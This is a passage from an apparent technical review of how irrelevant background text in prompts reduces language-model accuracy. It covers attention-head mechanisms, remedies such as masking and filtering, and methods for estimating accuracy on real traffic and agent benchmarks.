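| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 5.7 | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 4.0 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 2.5 | 14% |

The models that cut their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy. With only five models, this could be a coincidence, but it fits where the cuts occurred. In the three models examined more closely, most of the missing text would have come after the first candidate answer, when a model normally checks its work. In a test of two of the models, the accuracy losses were also concentrated on medium and hard problems.

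Shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest cut in the study. Its reasoning on GPQA shrank by 74% after one unrelated question earlier in the conversation, but its accuracy fell by less than a point. GPT-oss-120B's accuracy on GPQA fell from 78.3% to 57.6% after the Shakespeare text. It ran at a very high reasoning setting, so its score without the background text depended on long reasoning, which the background cut by about two thirds.

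A prompt that demanded maximum effort didn't solve the problem. With Shakespeare's plays in the context, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Gemma but lowered it by 2.2 for GPT-oss-120B, whose reasoning was still about half as long as it was without the plays.

Some newer models may not shorten their reasoning at all. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-oss-120B at high effort used 20% fewer reasoning tokens when background was added, while GPT-5.5 used about the same number and GPT-5.4 used 10% more. The background in this experiment was much shorter than the Shakespeare text, and the MMLU-Pro questions were easier than Olympiad problems, so the two studies don't show whether the GPT-5 models would also avoid shortening their reasoning on Olympiad problems.

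### Model size

Larger models may resist some kinds of context better and others worse. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how much a word's appearance in the context makes a model favour it as the answer. For a prompt such as "Calculator. The capital of Germany is", the measure is the rise in the model's logit for "Calculator" as the next word. A logit is the score a model computes for a word before converting scores into probabilities. A rise of Δ multiplies the word's odds by e^Δ relative to a word whose logit stays the same.

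They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and fitted the curve

E(N) = a · Nᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters and E is the average rise in the distracting word's logit. A negative b means that larger models are less affected. They then repeated the test on a second family, Pythia.

| Context | b, Cerebras-GPT | b, Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.33 | −0.26 |
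| Related | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| Irrelevant | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Random | +0.22 | +0.16 |

From the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to the largest, the logit boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. A boost of 1.97 makes a word about seven times as likely relative to an unaffected one, but "Calculator" is so unlikely to begin with as the capital of Germany that it would usually remain an unlikely answer. The models' logits for correct answers without context also rose with size.

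These results give a reason not to expect size alone to remove every effect of background, but they don't show that larger models make more mistakes when the background is irrelevant. The models are also small by current standards and weren't trained to follow instructions, so extending the curves to a frontier model would be a guess.

### Training stages

Post-training turns a base model, which has learned to predict text, into an assistant. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training on MMLU, using 1,000 tokens of background. They measured the probability of the correct option directly to avoid sampling noise. For Qwen3.5-9B, post-training raised clean accuracy by only 1.3 points, but INS rose from 3.7 to 6.3 and WTD from 13.7 to 21.3. For Gemma-4-12B, accuracy rose by 20 points and WTD rose from 24.5 to 40.7.

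The Qwen comparison is easier to interpret because, after post-training, Gemma had many more correct answers to lose. Even for Qwen, part of the rise may come from greater confidence. If post-training pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, each flip changes the probability more.

Intermediate versions of the Olmo 3 models are public, so researchers can see when the instability appears. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it grew during initial training as accuracy improved. Training on example responses then increased it substantially with little change in accuracy, and training on preferences between responses increased it again.

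Average accuracy shows a different pattern for the reasoning versions of the same model. Rodionov and colleagues found that Shakespeare lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems by 3.1 points after the example-response stage, 2.5 after preference training and 2.0 at the end. The experiments differ in their questions and in whether the model reasons, so their results don't contradict each other. They show that a developer could see the average drop in accuracy shrink during training without learning whether individual answers have become more stable.

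Training data also affects how easily irrelevant context distracts a model. A recent model can do well on long-context benchmarks and still be easy to distract. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, training on artificial long documents improved the model's scores on standard long-context benchmarks. But giving it documents that lacked the answer still lowered its scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%, compared with giving it none. After the developers added training examples with irrelevant context, the drop was 10%.

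### Tasks with many steps

An agent that edits code or searches the web makes many decisions in a row, so even rare failures could add up. If background context causes an error in one step out of 200, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such error in 100 steps is about 39%. An agent can correct some mistakes later, but not if it has already deleted the file or sent the email.

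*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) offers some evidence on whether background has this cumulative effect. It compared agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps, with and without padding in the context. Padding lowered the success rate, but success declined with the number of steps at about the same rate in both conditions. If padding had added a risk of failure at every step, the decline should have been steeper with padding. In this test, the effect of padding was closer to a fixed reduction in the success rate, and the difficulty of carrying out many dependent steps explained most of the decline.

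## Why irrelevant text changes an answer, and whether it can be prevented

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that models misuse irrelevant numbers because their training problems contained only relevant ones. If so, training on problems with irrelevant facts should fix this. But a model has to use what is in its prompt to answer from an attached document or follow an example. If background and evidence affect answers through the same internal mechanisms, reducing the effect of background may also weaken the model's use of evidence. Researchers have tested this by examining the internals of small open models and disabling parts of them.

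### Words in the prompt become more likely

When a word appears anywhere in a prompt, a language model tends to give it a higher logit (the score the model later converts into a probability). Niu and colleagues named this effect contextual entrainment. It occurred in all five models they tested, and the word doesn't have to be relevant. Putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" more likely as the answer. Words like this usually start with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and appearing in the prompt can multiply that probability by 10 to 100.

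Researchers already knew that models complete repeated patterns. If "A B" occurs early in a text, a second "A" makes "B" likely to follow. Entrainment, by contrast, can occur without a second "A".

Even a hundredfold increase seldom turns "Promotion" into the model's answer. Let ℓ_g be the logit of the right answer and ℓ_d that of the distracting word, and let Δ_g and Δ_d be the changes that the added text causes. The distracting word overtakes the right one only if

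Δ_d − Δ_g > ℓ_g − ℓ_d.

On questions about capital cities, Llama-3.1-8B scored the right city an average of 10.76 above the distracting city. Adding a statement about another country's capital raised the distracting city's score by 4.24 and the right city's by 1.17, which cut the lead to 7.69. The distracting city rose from about 1,757th among the candidates to about 38th, but the right city stayed first. Entrainment should therefore matter most when the right answer has a small lead, which fits Hong and colleagues' finding that medical answers with narrow margins flipped most often.

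In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) found the same tendency for whole sentences across 26 models. They also had six models answer questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" in their own words. The table gives average accuracy, calculated from the paper's results, for three base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

| Statement before the question | Base | Instruction-tuned |
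|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 80.3% |
| "Paris is part of France." | 35.6% | 76.2% |
| "Tokyo is part of France." | 29.9% | 63.0% |

Only the sentence about Paris is background. It cost the base models 32 points and the tuned ones 4, so instruction tuning removed most of the loss. (Base models tend to continue a text instead of answering it, which may account for part of their loss.)

Training seems able to stop a model from repeating a stray fact without making the model more stable in general. When Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the post-trained versions were less stable on individual questions, and Qwen3.5-9B's average loss from irrelevant text grew from 1.0 to 4.5 points.

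### How "Computers are useful" weakens "Berlin"

Entrainment explains why "Computers" becomes more likely after a sentence about computers, but not why the right answer's logit falls. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", and the logit of "Berlin" dropped by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers and simulations lowered it by 2.3. Relative to a word whose logit stays the same, the odds of "Berlin" fall to a third of their original value with the short sentence and a tenth with the longer one.

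The model keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the current token's list, in proportions that sum to one. Other components, called MLPs, work on one token at a time. The model predicts the next word from the last token's list (here, the list for "is").

The MLPs add information associated with the country at "Germany". They do so almost unchanged when the sentence about computers comes first, so the model hasn't lost what it stores about Germany. The MLPs also add associations with the word "Computers" when they process it.

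Some attention heads then copy the identity of earlier words to the last token. Kukreja and colleagues showed this by replacing the information a head took from one word while holding its attention fixed. The head's output shifted towards the replacement word. Heads in the middle layers that attend to answers of the right type, such as a city, give the unrelated sentence about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer stated in the prompt.

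The irrelevant sentence also changes the output of another small group of attention heads, which the paper calls intrusion heads. When the question appears alone, these heads attend to its words and to a marker at the start of the text. When the sentence comes before the question, part of their attention shifts to the sentence. Their output then favours "Computers" and related words more, and "Berlin" less. Support for "Berlin" falls almost entirely because the question's own words contribute less to it, not because "Computers" directly reduces it.

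Irrelevant text changes an answer partly because a head's attention proportions must sum to one. The head's output is o = P + U, where P comes from the added sentence and U from everything else. If all of the head's attention was on the question and 40% moves to the sentence about computers, U shrinks to 60% of its former size even if nothing else changes.

The evidence for this account has several limits. For each question, the researchers normally used the irrelevant sentence that did the most damage, so the measured effects are larger than those of ordinary text, though randomly chosen sentences involved the same components. In Qwen2.5-7B, short irrelevant statements raised the right answer's logit by an average of 0.5 instead of lowering it. All five models are open base models with at most about 8 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2024 and not trained as assistants. It is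 still unknown whether frontier models have intrusion heads.

### What copying cannot explain

Copying does not easily explain the effect of Zhang and colleagues' pseudo-words. These strings of random letters hardly overlap with the words in the question or its possible answers, so a model that becomes more likely to repeat them should not favor any wrong option. Yet they changed the answers of much newer models. They also corrected some wrong answers, which copying nonsense seems unlikely to do.

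A better candidate explanation is that the model's attention moves away from the question, because any text might cause that. Kukreja and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they compared the irrelevant sentence with neutral filler, the difference in support for the right answer shrank considerably, so filler seems to cause a good part of the loss too. The same process might also weaken a wrong answer the model was about to give, although that is a guess.

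However, the fall in the right answer's logit levelled off at about 50 tokens in the small models, whereas the worst losses in GPT-5.4 kept growing up to 10,000 tokens. A single random word such as "Calculator" lowered the logit for "Berlin" by only 0.2. The effect in the small models may therefore explain part of what happens in the large ones, but probably not all of it.

Copying and lost support also seem to involve different heads. None of the twenty heads with the highest intrusion scores was among those identified for entrainment. A remedy for copying could therefore leave the loss of support unchanged.

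### Masking attention heads

Besides instructions in the prompt and longer reasoning, which help to some extent, a developer can change the model's internals, filter its input or train it differently. To compare remedies, take the share of the lost accuracy that each one restores:

recovery = (accuracy with remedy − accuracy with background) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with background).

Kukreja and colleagues measured how much of the loss is reversible with an oracle, a test that relies on information no deployed system would have. They ran each question with and without the background, then copied the last token's internal values at one layer from the run without background into the run with it. This recovered 97.6% of the loss on average, so nearly all the damage passes through the last token at that layer. The method isn't a practical remedy, because it requires running the question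 without the background, which already gives the answer it is meant to recover.

Their practical version blocks about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. If a head gave a share *a* of its attention to that text, the rest of its attention grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), and its output changes by

−P + [*a*/(1 − *a*)] · U.

When *a* is 40%, the mask removes the distracting contribution, P, and increases the question's contribution, U, by two thirds. The table shows the recovery on four tasks, averaged over four models.

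| Background added | Oracle | About ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant quantities in generated arithmetic problems (GSM-DC) | 96.7% | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| One sentence in Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems | 108.8% | 58.5% | 27.8% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs alongside the two needed ones (HotpotQA) | 85.5% | 48.5% | 29.5% |
| Research abstracts alongside the needed one (PubMedQA) | 99.3% | 63.3% | 35.9% |

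If background lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%, recovering 57% of that loss, the average, brings it back to about 71%. Masking twenty heads helped less than masking ten because some of the additional heads also help the model use evidence.

The same conflict was stronger when the researchers replaced the outputs of all the attention heads in the middle third of the layers with their clean versions. In most of the models, this restored 41% to 90% of the right answer's lost logit, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit from a prompt that stated the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered none of the loss from long irrelevant paragraphs. In these small models, then, the use and misuse of context are hard to separate across the middle layers but largely separable in a few selected heads. The paper reports that the ten-head mask mostly preserves the benefit of a stated answer but does not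 guarantee it.

That benefit matters because the mask doesn't identify which text is relevant. Someone has to mark the positions it covers, and a system that could already detect irrelevant passages could delete them instead. The mask is therefore useful only if a developer can apply it to everything attached to a question, relevant or not. It also requires access to the model's internals, so customers of closed models can't use it.

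### Masking the heads that copy

Niu and colleagues had earlier tried to switch off entrainment. They gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads a learnable on-off switch and trained the switches to favour the right answer over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For capital cities, turning off 36 heads moved the distracting city from about 38th place to about 1,290th in the model's ranking. Performance fell by 0.2% to 3% on tasks where the model has to follow examples in the prompt, such as translation and spelling correction.

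However, the search found different heads for each kind of fact, between 30 and 110 at a time. In deployment, nobody can know in advance whether the next question will be about capitals or the colour of fruit. Two later papers therefore looked for heads that work for many kinds of fact.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched for heads using a mixture of 19 kinds of prompt, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Of the 80 heads they selected, 75 also turned up in at least one search on a single kind. Switching off the 80 heads restored an average of 146% of the lead that the right answer had lost, compared with 140% for heads chosen on the matching kind. It also did less damage to the completion of ordinary facts. Niu and colleagues' conclusion that the heads are specific to each task was therefore too strong.

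A recovery above 100% means that the mask puts the right answer further ahead than it was without the distracting sentence. Zheng and Shi counted only prompts where the distracting fact had cut the right answer's lead by at least 0.5, about three quarters of the test set, so their averages give little information about how the mask affects the rest.

Liu and Chu give accuracy figures that show the trade-off more directly. These are averages over their six models.

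| Heads switched off | No added statement | Distracting statement first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Heads chosen for each kind of fact | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared heads (2% to 4% of the total) | 75.2% | 64.5% |

The shared heads recover 3.8 of the 16.8 lost points, less than a quarter, at a cost of 2.3 points on clean questions. If a remedy gains g points on inputs with background and costs c points on the others, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of inputs with background exceeds

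c/(g + c).

Here that is 2.3/6.1, or about 38%. The average doesn't show that the instruction-tuned models kept nearly all of their clean accuracy, while the base version of Gemma-2-9B lost 8.7 points. The claim in the paper's abstract that the mask doesn't hurt performance fits only the tuned models.

### Filtering the input

A filter removes background before the model reads it, so it works on closed models and doesn't require knowing why irrelevant text changes an answer. Yoran and colleagues proposed one for retrieval systems. According to Niu and colleagues, it uses a natural language inference model to remove irrelevant context.

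A filter's cost comes from the evidence it removes by mistake. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right with only the needed passage, 85% when background surrounds it, and 50% without it. A filter that removes all the background, but also drops the needed passage for a share s of questions, gives an accuracy of

90% − 40s points.

This is better than 85% only if s is below 12.5%. If the model improves and background lowers its accuracy by only one point, s must be below 2.5% for the filter to raise average accuracy. Filtering is therefore harder to justify on that measure for better models, although it could still prevent some of the large changes on individual questions.

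Filters also help less when a model already handles irrelevant text well. In the truncation experiment with Claude Opus, cutting only the irrelevant text from long conversations lowered the score slightly. In some fields, recognising evidence also takes expertise, so a general-purpose filter might well delete the mention of the earring from the woman's account of losing consciousness.

### Training with irrelevant text

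Training can teach a model to tell relevant text from irrelevant text on its own. According to Zhang and colleagues, Yoran and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that irrelevant passages can harm models that use retrieval unless those models are explicitly trained to handle them. AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base was recently trained this way to reduce the harm from unhelpful documents.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* studies training under tighter control. Each problem in its test set, GSM-DC, starts as a graph in which nodes are quantities and arrows show which quantities determine others. A program marks the path that leads to the answer, adds extra nodes off that path, turns everything into sentences and shuffles them. In one problem, a campus has three T&T Supermarkets, a science park has one more Zion Market than the campus has T&T Supermarkets, and the campus has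 four times as many meat markets as the park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of meat markets. The problem also gives the number of supermarkets on another campus and a formula for the number of seafood shops, neither of which is needed.

Because the program has the path, it can check every step of a solution. In five-step problems, GPT-4.1 got every step right 26% of the time with one irrelevant item and 2% of the time with 15. Its final answers were less affected. GPT-4.1 is an early-2025 model, and real messages rarely look like these puzzles, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current deployment.

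GSM-DC is more useful as a training experiment. Models trained on problems with many irrelevant items did better than models trained with fewer, including on problems unlike those in training. Adding a second model to score partial solutions allowed a search to drop lines of reasoning that had gone wrong. This improved results on unfamiliar problems by up to a further 6.29%, but each answer took more computation. The relevant and irrelevant sentences look alike, so a model that learned to ignore most of the text would miss facts it needed.

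The mix of training data can affect stability even when it isn't designed to. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of Olmo 3 trained from the same early checkpoint on different data. The version trained on question-and-answer data reached 44.9% on MMLU with an instability of 6.5, while the one trained on maths, code and reasoning reached 43.1% with an instability of 5.2. The developers' final mixture had both the highest accuracy, 47.4%, and the highest instability, 6.9. With only one run of each version, these differences may not generalise, but they suggest that sensitivity to background is not a fixed property of the architecture.

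### Whether a remedy transfers to other background

A developer can't train on every kind of text that users will send, so a remedy has to work on kinds it wasn't built for. One way to measure this is the ratio

transfer = gain on a new kind of background / gain on the kind used in training.

Jia and Liang's retrained model gained 35.6 points on the type of added sentence it had seen in training and 4.9 points, about 14% as much, on the altered type. Naik and colleagues' model also lost most of its advantage when the tautology changed. Both models were small and trained for a single task.

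GSM-DC reports a more favourable result for larger or smaller amounts of irrelevant text, but the new problems still use the same sentence templates. Models trained on problems of two to seven steps were much less accurate on problems that needed more steps, and the researchers had to add longer problems to the training set.

Masking the intrusion heads helped on new kinds of question more than one might expect. Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads once, using factual prompts such as the one about Germany, and masking those heads recovered about half or more of the loss on arithmetic, encyclopedia and medical research questions. Zheng and Shi found weaker transfer for the heads that copy. A set chosen on one kind of fact did best on that kind, less well on related kinds and worst on unrelated ones. Choosing the heads using a mixture of kinds solved much of this problem, which suggests that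 varied training data would help too.

There is reason to expect that a remedy for one kind of background would leave many failures from other kinds in current models, since different kinds affected only partly overlapping sets of questions in GPT-5.4. The AliceAI result concerns documents that lack the answer. To find out whether the model also became steadier after twenty unrelated questions in the same conversation, its developers would have to leave that kind of background out of the training data and test on it.

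## How to estimate accuracy on the inputs a system will receive

The most direct way for a company to estimate how often a model will be wrong in use is to label a random sample of its customers' messages and count the model's errors. But labelling is slow, and if the model scores poorly, the company won't know whether background text or harder questions caused the errors. It can separate the two by attaching background text from its own traffic to questions whose answers it already knows.

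### Building the test

1. Draw a random sample of real messages, remove personal details, and have people separate the background from the task content.
2. Sort the messages by how much background they contain, and record how common each kind is.
3. Attach the background to questions with known answers. Pick it at random from messages on similar subjects, and put it where users put it.
4. Give the bare questions to one group of people and the versions with background to another, to check that the correct answers are still the same.
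5. Run the model on every question twice without background and once with it.

If no answers change among n questions, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3/n, so it takes 300 questions without a change to show that the rate is at most about 1%.

Sometimes the background changes the correct answer. A company that wants to measure the effect of irrelevant text should leave such questions out. If it wants to estimate deployed accuracy, it should keep them and correct their labels, because real messages also contain incidental details that matter.

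### Weighting by kind of input

The overall estimate is the accuracy on each kind of input, weighted by its share of the traffic:

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_k a_k.

Suppose 40% of messages contain only a question, 50% come with a short background and 10% come with a long one.

| Kind of input | Share of traffic | Accuracy | Share × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 40% | 90% | 36.0 |
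| Short background | 50% | 87% | 43.5 |
| Long background | 10% | 75% | 7.5 |
| All inputs | 100% | | 87.0 |

The estimate is 87%, three points below the score on bare questions. Messages with a long background make up only a tenth of the traffic but cause half of that loss. If customers start pasting in more documents and the shares shift to 30%, 40% and 30%, accuracy falls to 84.3% even if the model stays the same, so the company has to update the shares from time to time.

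This calculation assumes that people ask the same questions whatever they attach. Someone who pastes in a 40-page insurance policy may ask a harder question than someone who attaches nothing. The 87% in the accuracy identity is accuracy with background. A small labelled sample of real messages is still useful for measuring the rest of the gap. If the model gets only 80% of 200 real messages right, sampling error is unlikely to explain the 7-point shortfall, so something other than the background is probably lowering accuracy too.

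### The margin of error

Because each question appears with and without background, the company can compare the two answers directly. With n negative flips and p positive flips among N questions, the 95% margin of error on the change in accuracy is approximately

1.96 × √[(n + p) − (n − p)²/N] / N.

With 80 negative and 30 positive flips in 1,000 questions, the loss is 5.0 points, plus or minus about 2.0. If the company had used a different set of 1,000 questions for each condition, the margin of error would be 2.9 points, because one set might by chance have had more hard questions. It would then need about 2,000 questions per condition to match the paired test's precision.

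Pairing helps even more when flips are rare, as they may be for a strong model. With eight negative and three positive flips, the loss is 0.5 points, plus or minus 0.65, whereas separate samples would give a margin of about 2.7. Even the paired result is compatible with no loss. If flips stayed equally common, 4,000 questions would halve the paired margin, which would be enough to distinguish a 0.5-point loss from zero.

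Two mistakes can make the results look more precise than they are. One is reusing the same background text. If 1,000 questions share only 20 documents, one unusually distracting document affects 50 questions, and the formula gives too small a margin of error. The other is testing too few long inputs. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of 8.5 points. Testing 400 long inputs instead halves the margin, and the company can still give them a weight of 10% in the overall estimate.

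### Why the clean questions need a second run

A model can give different answers to the same text depending on how the server processes it. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) measured this in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. They trained 180 small text classifiers, kept the 158 that did clearly better than guessing, and varied the serving conditions without changing the text or the models' weights.

Servers often process inputs in batches and fill the shorter ones with blank tokens until all have the same length. Changing the amount of padding changed about one in five labels from the classifiers based on GPT-2, an older language model, but none from those based on BERT. The GPT-2 classifiers put the blanks on the left and counted them when numbering the words, so extra padding gave every real word a higher position number. Numbering only the real words, during both training and use, removed the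 effect. Changing the padding did not change any labels from two newer pretrained models, Qwen3 and ModernBERT.

Padding matters when testing the effect of background context because a long input adds padding to the other inputs in its batch. An experimenter who runs the bare questions in one batch and the long versions in another changes the serving conditions as well as the text.

Batch size and numerical precision can also affect predictions. Changing only the batch size caused no label changes in 226,104 comparisons at full precision, but in a common lower-precision format it moved one prediction's probabilities by 56.7 percentage points. Moving the classifiers from a GPU at full precision to a CPU with 8-bit numbers changed about 0.3% of labels for the standard BERT classifier, 5.6% for the GPT-2 classifiers that compare how likely the text is under each label, and 39% for the worst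 of those GPT-2 classifiers.

Kasa and colleagues also show which predictions are at risk. Let m be the gap between the probabilities of the top two labels. Let TV be half the sum of the absolute changes in all the labels' probabilities. No single probability can change by more than TV, so the gap can shrink by at most twice that amount, and the label can change only if

m ≤ 2 · TV.

If a classifier assigns 70% to "complaint" and 20% to "praise", the gap is 50 points, and the label can't change unless the probabilities shift by at least 25 points in total variation distance. In one test, rerunning the 22% of predictions with the smallest gaps caught all 44 label changes.

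These were small classifiers, most of them trained from scratch, so their flip rates may not apply to a large hosted model. But the results show why the control has to run under the same conditions as the background test. Repeating a prediction in an identical set-up always gave exactly the same scores, so an immediate rerun on the same machine could miss variation that later affects the run with background. Customers of a hosted model usually can't choose the batch size or the hardware, but they can shuffle all three versions of every question together and send them over the same period, so that changes in serving conditions affect all three about equally.

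Suppose 110 of 1,000 answers differ between the first clean run and the run with background, and 40 differ between the two clean runs. About 70 of the changes are then beyond normal variation between runs, though this subtraction gives only a rough estimate. The average loss in accuracy needs no such correction if the same random variation affects every run, because that variation widens the margin of error but doesn't favour either condition.

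### A benchmark estimate compared with results in use

Weighting test results to match real inputs can bring an estimate much closer to accuracy in use, as an example from business software suggests. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) studied models that assign a product code to each line of an organisation's purchase records, such as "MISC PLUMBING SUPPLIES BLDG 4". The relevant difference between inputs is whether a model has seen the same text before, so the example tests weighting, not the effect of background.

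Organisations often buy the same things again. When Gupta randomly split the purchase records of California's state government into training and test sets, 60.7% of the test lines had text that also appeared in the training set. The best simple classifier scored 56.0% on text it had seen and 31.9% on new text. It trained on only part of the available data, so the share it had seen was 58.2%, and the weighted average is

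0.582 × 56.0 + 0.418 × 31.9 = 45.9.

This equals its overall test score. But in SpendSide, the commercial product that Gupta studied, the model rarely sees repeated text, because the software first looks for a match among lines the customer has already coded and sends only the unmatched lines to the model. The appropriate estimate is therefore the score on new text, which was 31.9% for this classifier and 34.8% for one that looks up the earlier line closest in meaning.

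During one month, reviewers at three organisations acted on 1,084 of the model's suggestions and accepted 351 of them unchanged (32.4%, 95% interval 29.7% to 35.2%). Both estimates are consistent with this result, but the overall score of 45.9% would have overestimated it by a wide margin.

However, the close match depends on the data set used for the estimate. Gupta also tested the same two methods on records of Washington state agencies' Amazon purchases, where they scored 69.4% and 76.6% on new text. He compared the product with the California results because the short descriptions in the California data resemble those in the product. The three organisations' acceptance rates also differed by about nine points, with one below both estimates and another above both, so neither estimate would have been reliable for every customer.

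Acceptance is also different from accuracy. If A is the model's accuracy, and reviewers accept a share g of its correct suggestions and a share h of its wrong ones, then

acceptance rate = A·g + (1 − A)·h.

A model with 25% accuracy would have an acceptance rate of 32.5% if reviewers accepted every correct suggestion and a tenth of the wrong ones. A model with 36% accuracy would have nearly the same rate, 32.4%, if reviewers rejected every wrong suggestion and a tenth of the correct ones. Reviewers may accept a wrong code because it looks plausible, or replace an acceptable code with one they prefer. The reviewed suggestions were also not a random sample.

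Gupta discloses a conflict of interest, since he founded the company that develops SpendSide. Nobody independent checked the figures from its customers, who used the product for free. He argues that a biased author would have reported an acceptance rate above both estimates. But he also built the benchmark, and a close match makes the benchmark look good, so this argument is only slightly reassuring. Other researchers can rerun the part that uses public data.

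The mix of test inputs can also mislead a buyer about which model is better. On a random split of the Washington data, a method that looks up the most similar earlier purchase scored 87.5%, and a trained neural network scored 87.1%. When Gupta split the data by item text, date or supplier, the network led by 2.3 to 3.6 points.

### From single steps to whole tasks

When an agent works through many steps, a small loss of accuracy per step can become a large loss per task. If a task has 20 independent steps and any error ruins it, an agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of tasks. If background context lowers the accuracy per step to 97%, the agent completes about 54%.

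Those figures depend on the errors being independent. If the 3% of errors all fell on the same 3% of tasks, the agent would complete the other 97%. The padding experiment in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* is also a reason not to assume that background adds a new risk at every step. A company should therefore test the agent on whole tasks and repeat each one several times.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this with 15 models on two agent benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. They ran each task five times and calculated what they call outcome consistency. If p_t is the share of successful runs on task t, and there are T tasks, then

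C = [(2p₁ − 1)² + (2p₂ − 1)² + … + (2p_T − 1)²] / T.

An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1. An agent that completes each task in three of five runs has the same average success rate but a consistency of 0.04. It is easier to find out which tasks to withhold from the consistent agent.

Even recent models were only modestly consistent, although random sampling was turned off wherever possible. Some of the remaining variation may come from serving conditions like those Kasa and colleagues studied. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

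Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness separately. They change the task or its environment and calculate

R = min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1).

This measure can miss a large effect. In the earlier example with 80 flips in each direction, R would be 1 even though 16% of the outputs changed. The cap at 1 also removes chance gains but keeps chance losses, so the average of many such scores would fall slightly below 1 even if the change had no effect.

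The main results also don't measure the effect of background. The researchers reworded instructions, simulated software faults and changed data formats, but they added irrelevant text only in their most severe setting, and the main runs used the medium one. Some of the rewording may also make a task easier. For example, one question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version asks for the population of Paris. If a model does better because the question already names the city, the cap hides that gain.

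### Benchmarks that include background from the start

Some benchmarks avoid artificial insertions by building each task around a large collection of files. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes one such test from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The test's 91 tasks belong to four simulated business projects with nearly 2,000 source files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. An agent has to search these files and produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation.

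When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. A model can score this low even if it meets most of the criteria. If each task had 30 independent criteria and a model met each one 90% of the time, it would meet all 30 on about 4% of tasks.

AA-Briefcase resembles office work much more closely than a question with an added sentence does, but its scores combine several kinds of difficulty. The strongest group of models met about 55% of the criteria that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Those files are task content rather than background, because the models needed them to meet the criteria. Criteria that need more files may also require harder analysis. Some files also contradict each other, so the benchmark tests whether a model can resolve conflicts as well as ignore irrelevant text.

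The scoring adds further uncertainty. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts each task once, so the results don't show how much a second attempt would differ. Other language models grade the work, and for the pass-or-fail criteria they receive the submitted work but not the source files.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* reports its main result as an Elo rating, a scale from chess that ranks competitors by their results against each other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 1,811 points on the leaderboard and Claude Opus 5 has 1,653. On the usual Elo scale, Sonnet 5.5 would win about 71% of comparisons between them. The ratings help a buyer choose between the two models, but they don't show whether either one does most tasks well.

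Other benchmarks with attached documents have similar limits. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) gives models source documents for tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine, but the models need to reason over those documents to answer. GDP.pdf, which Artificial Analysis also runs, has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages. Models attempt each task five times, which gives some idea of normal variation. A low score could still come from the questions, the length of the documents or the irrelevant pages.

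A trimmed version of AA-Briefcase could separate some of these causes. Artificial Analysis has already identified the smallest set of files that a model must read to meet each criterion. It could rerun every task with only the files its criteria require and compare the results with those from the full collection. The difference would reflect both the difficulty of finding the right files and the distraction caused by the others, and an agent in a real office faces both.
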